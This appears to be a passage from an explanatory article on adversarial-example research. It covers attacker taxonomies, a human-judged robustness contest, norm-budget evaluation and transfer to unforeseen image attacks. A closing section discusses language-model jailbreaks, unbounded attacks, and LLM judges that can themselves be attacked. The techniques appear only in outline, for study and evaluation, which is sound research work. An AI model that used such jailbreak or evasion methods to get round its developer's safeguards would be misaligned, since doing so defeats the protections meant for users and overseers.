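Some images are never seen by a person. Borji gives the example of a system that verifies faces in millions of images, where having someone check each one would defeat the purpose of automation. He concludes that errors caused by visible changes matter as much as those caused by invisible ones, and may be more common.

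A faint change can still be useful to an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues mention that it may be easier to deny and may go unnoticed for longer. But an attacker who fails with a faint change can try a visible one, so a defender can't assume attacks will be faint.

People may also keep a change small for reasons other than avoiding notice. Those who alter their own photographs to protect their privacy usually want the pictures to stay presentable, and the limit on the perturbation then describes how much change they will accept.

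### Five kinds of attacker

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they may submit. In the first two rows of the table, the attacker has to start from a given input. In each of the other rows, the attacker can choose or build any input that meets that row's condition.

| Type of input | Condition on the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Nobody can tell it from the original | None found |
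| Content-preserving perturbation | It still shows the same particular content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | It looks like a real input | A disguise worn past guards who don't know the wearer |
| Content-constrained input | It carries a required kind of content or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | None | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

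People who watch an illegal stream want to see the match and will put up with obvious changes to the picture. Malware has to run, but its appearance doesn't matter. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need an indistinguishable change and found no compelling example. The more recent attacks on shopping agents come closer to needing such a change, because buyers may see the altered thumbnail, but Seip and Hein still accepted noise that a buyer might notice.

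The table covers four of the five questions about the bicycle photograph. An indistinguishable change leaves no visible difference, and a content-preserving one keeps the same item. A non-suspicious input shows no sign of editing, and a content-constrained one can show any bicycle and keep the label "bicycle". No attacker in the table needs a small computed distance for its own sake. Yet Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, which gave the attacker a randomly drawn input and limited changes to it with an L-p budget.

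They also tried changes that preserved the image's content, without limiting the distance from the original. They attacked the handwritten-digit network of Mądry and colleagues, at the time the best defence against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Altering only the background reduced the network's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also made the network misclassify it, after a median of six tries.

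### A contest with human judges

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that would judge attacks by whether people agreed on what an image showed, instead of by its distance from an original. A defender would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker would get the model's code and weights and could submit any image. The attack would succeed if every human judge saw an unambiguous bird and the model answered "bicycle", or the other way round.

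A model could avoid all mistakes by always abstaining, so the rules required it to answer correctly on at least 80 per cent of a private set of clean photographs. The rules let it abstain on any attacked image. Half the prize money would go to the first selected defence that survived 90 days of attacks, and the rest to people who broke defences.

Requiring unanimity favours the defender, because a picture that one judge finds unclear does not count. It also excludes static that a model confidently calls a bird, since no judge would see a bicycle in it. But an image does not have to look natural, so a crude drawing of a bicycle could qualify if all the judges recognised it. "Unrestricted" here therefore includes images that would fail SCOOTER's test for signs of modification.

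Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that human labels allowed the challenge to accept arbitrary images instead of slightly modified test images. Human labeling also made each attack expensive to check, and the proposed rules limited each team to ten submissions a day.

Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: small L-infinity changes, small L-2 changes, and rotations and shifts. Models could abstain on a fifth of the images. In September 2018 an ordinary network scored 92.2 per cent on rotated and shifted images, but 1.6 per cent under the L-infinity attack and 4.0 per cent under the L-2 attack. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a network that scored 100 per cent on all three. In April 2020 the organisers were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest, according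 to Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, a copy of the contest's web page.

Brown and colleagues do not seem to have launched the open contest. A listing of the contest's code, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, updated in December 2025, still dates the last change to 17 September 2020. The perfect score in the warm-up is poor evidence that anyone could have won the main prize. Brown and colleagues had expected many entries to do well against the three fixed attacks and fail against others, which was one reason they wanted an open contest.

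### What a norm budget makes possible

With a norm budget, a program can check an attack without human judges. If every image within ε of a labelled photograph has the same label as the photograph, the program can subtract the original from the altered image and compare the model's output with the stored label. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation.

Not having people label the altered images saves a lot of money. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues had four people label each image and paid 5 cents per label. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. Labelling those results the same way would have cost $20,000 for each source image.

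A budget also makes proofs possible. In the four-pixel example, the cat score is −96.8 and the absolute values of its weights add up to 2.8. A change of up to 34 levels per value can raise the score by at most 34 × 2.8 = 95.2, so the score stays below zero. This one multiplication covers all 8.9 million valid 8-bit pictures within that distance. Proofs for deep networks need more complicated bounds, but they also start from a precisely defined set of images, and nobody has such a definition for "all pictures that look real".

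Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe robustness within a norm budget as necessary but not sufficient. The reasoning is simple. Let S be the set of images within the budget and T a larger set that contains S, with every image keeping its label. An attacker who can use any image in T can also use the most damaging image in S, so

worst-case accuracy on T ≤ worst-case accuracy on S.

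A model with 40 per cent accuracy at 4/255 therefore cannot do better than 40 per cent against someone who can make those changes and others. The inequality fails if some images in S no longer match their labels, as happened with about 7 per cent in the CIFAR-10 test by Bartoldson and colleagues. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who can't make the changes in S, such as someone with a sticker, who cannot adjust every pixel of a car's camera image by a chosen few levels.

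*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a reason to study robustness that doesn't require an attacker. Small perturbations can reduce a model to random guessing even on tasks where it normally beats people, but they affect people far less. Robustness therefore measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses.

The problem is still hard, even though the rules are simple. Measuring a distance takes little computation, but finding the worst image within that distance is computationally hard in general. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had shown by 2018 that a total of 18 defences were weaker than their designers had reported. Rando and colleagues still describe the problem as largely unsolved.

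### Whether norm-trained models resist other changes

Goodfellow and colleagues had meant the norm budget as a toy problem, according to Gilmer and colleagues, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in the latest version of their paper, from 2023. They built attacks of the form

x′ = A(x, δ) with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where A applies a visual effect and δ contains its settings. In the snow attack, δ controls the brightness of individual snowflakes. In the elastic attack, it controls how far each part of the image shifts. PGD searches for the most damaging settings. These attacks still have a budget, but it limits the effect's settings instead of the pixel values.

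Their main test averages a model's accuracy over eight such attacks, none of which the defender may use in training. To check whether the content survived, four people labelled each image. The majority label was correct for 95.4 per cent of clean images and 91.2 per cent of attacked ones. The lowest figure was 80.2 per cent, for an attack that imitates a corrupted file with shifted colour bands.

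The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. ConvNeXt and ViT are newer image classifier designs than ResNet-50, and DINOv2 is a large model trained on unlabelled images.

| Model | Training against attacks | Clean images | PGD, 4/255 | Eight other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50 | L-2, 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
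| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

Training on norm-bounded attacks helped only slightly and unevenly against attacks not used in training. For ResNet-50, L-infinity training raised accuracy from 0.1 to 15.6 per cent under the snow attack, but only from 0.9 to 1.2 per cent under an attack that overlays a striped noise pattern. L-2 training did better overall, although researchers more often use L-infinity.

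ConvNeXt-V2-large did better than both norm-trained ResNets on the eight attacks, even though it failed completely under PGD. This does not conflict with the inequality above, because the eight attacks do not include every change within a pixel budget. Kaufmann and colleagues credit larger models, better training data and pretraining for part of the progress.

DINOv2's lead is less certain, because its accuracy at 4/255 dropped from 15.3 per cent to zero when the researchers replaced plain PGD with stronger attacks from AutoAttack. The eight other attacks also rely on plain PGD, so its score of 27.7 per cent may also be too high.

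On 100 ImageNet categories, the perceptual training method of Laidlaw and colleagues scored 26.2 per cent on the eight attacks, compared with 25.0 for L-2 training and 17.5 for L-infinity training. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the score to 29.5 per cent.

Training with too large a budget can even make a network less robust to other kinds of attack, and testing it only against the kind used in training would miss this. In an earlier version of the same paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks with L-infinity budgets from 1 to 32 levels and scored them against each attack on a scale where 100 roughly matches a network trained against that attack. Raising the budget from 4 to 32 levels increased the score against L-infinity attacks from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average score against six other attacks from 42.3 to 31.8.

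Norm training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In the table, the L-infinity ResNet-50 gets 45.5 per cent of clean images wrong, compared with 23.9 per cent for the ordinary one. An attacker who is free to choose the picture doesn't have to alter anything, since some ordinary photographs already cause errors. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that lower accuracy on clean images should count as lower security.

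Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed in a separate passage. He argued that the right balance depends on how often attackers appear, and on whether they can find and repeat an error easily. The ResNet figures show what this means in practice. Let q be the share of images that come from an attacker with a 4/255 budget. The two networks get equally many images right when

76.1(1 − q) = 54.5(1 − q) + 38.9q,

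which gives q ≈ 0.36. If attacks make up less than 36 per cent of the images, the ordinary network makes fewer mistakes. A similar comparison of other models in the paper put the break-even point at 7.1 per cent. Both figures treat all mistakes as equally costly, which is wrong for a system where one successful attack does great damage.

### Language models and attacks with no original

Rando and colleagues argue that research on attacking and defending language models has become harder to assess, partly because it has no agreed bound on the attacker. Their main example is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden.

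Attacks on image classifiers need some link to an original because the correct answer depends on the picture. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". A language model's forbidden output is wrong whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original meaning to preserve, and there is no natural starting point from which to measure the size of a change. Rando and colleagues review six research areas and find the same difficulty in bounding attacks in all but one, which concerns whether a given text was in a model's training data.

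Without a bound, results are hard to compare. Two image attacks at 8/255 face the same limit, but two attacks on a language model may differ in prompt length, the number of conversation turns and whether the attacker can retrain the model. It is also unclear what should count as an attack. A model that repeats harmful text supplied by the user has produced forbidden content but revealed no new weakness.

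When an attack doesn't need to resemble an original, defenders lose the set of inputs over which they could prove a guarantee, and a reliable way to search for the worst case. Gradient methods find stronger attacks on images than people do, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on text than automated methods do. A text defence that survives an automated test may therefore have faced only weak attacks. Researchers also often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and that judge can be wrong or open to attack itself.

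The paper also answers several objections, including that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real attackers and could have set artificial limits on prompts if it had wanted them. Rando and colleagues accept that showing a real and immediate danger is valuable even when nobody can define "harmful" precisely. For scientific understanding, though, they recommend narrow formal problems like the norm budget, because researchers who can't solve those are unlikely to solve broader ones.

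Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The reply is that this may be progress against typical attacks, but most models still fail against the strongest ones. A further suggestion is that layers of safeguards may be enough in practice. The reply is that these layers do protect users but make it harder for outsiders to test a system rigorously.

Their recommendation seems to conflict with that of Gilmer and colleagues, who wanted fewer papers on norm budgets and more on realistic attackers, but the two are compatible if a budget is used for measurement rather than to describe what attackers do. Both groups ask researchers to say whether they are studying a real threat or a simplified problem. Nicholas Carlini helped design the 2018 contest without a norm limit and also co-wrote the 2025 paper, which treats the lack of formal bounds as a problem.

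Some image attacks have no original meaning to preserve. The Center for AI Safety's optimised images started from random noise, which has no correct label. A norm budget around that noise would limit how far the search could go without preserving anything a viewer cares about. A budget around a seller's photograph of a bicycle would at least start from an image of the item for sale.
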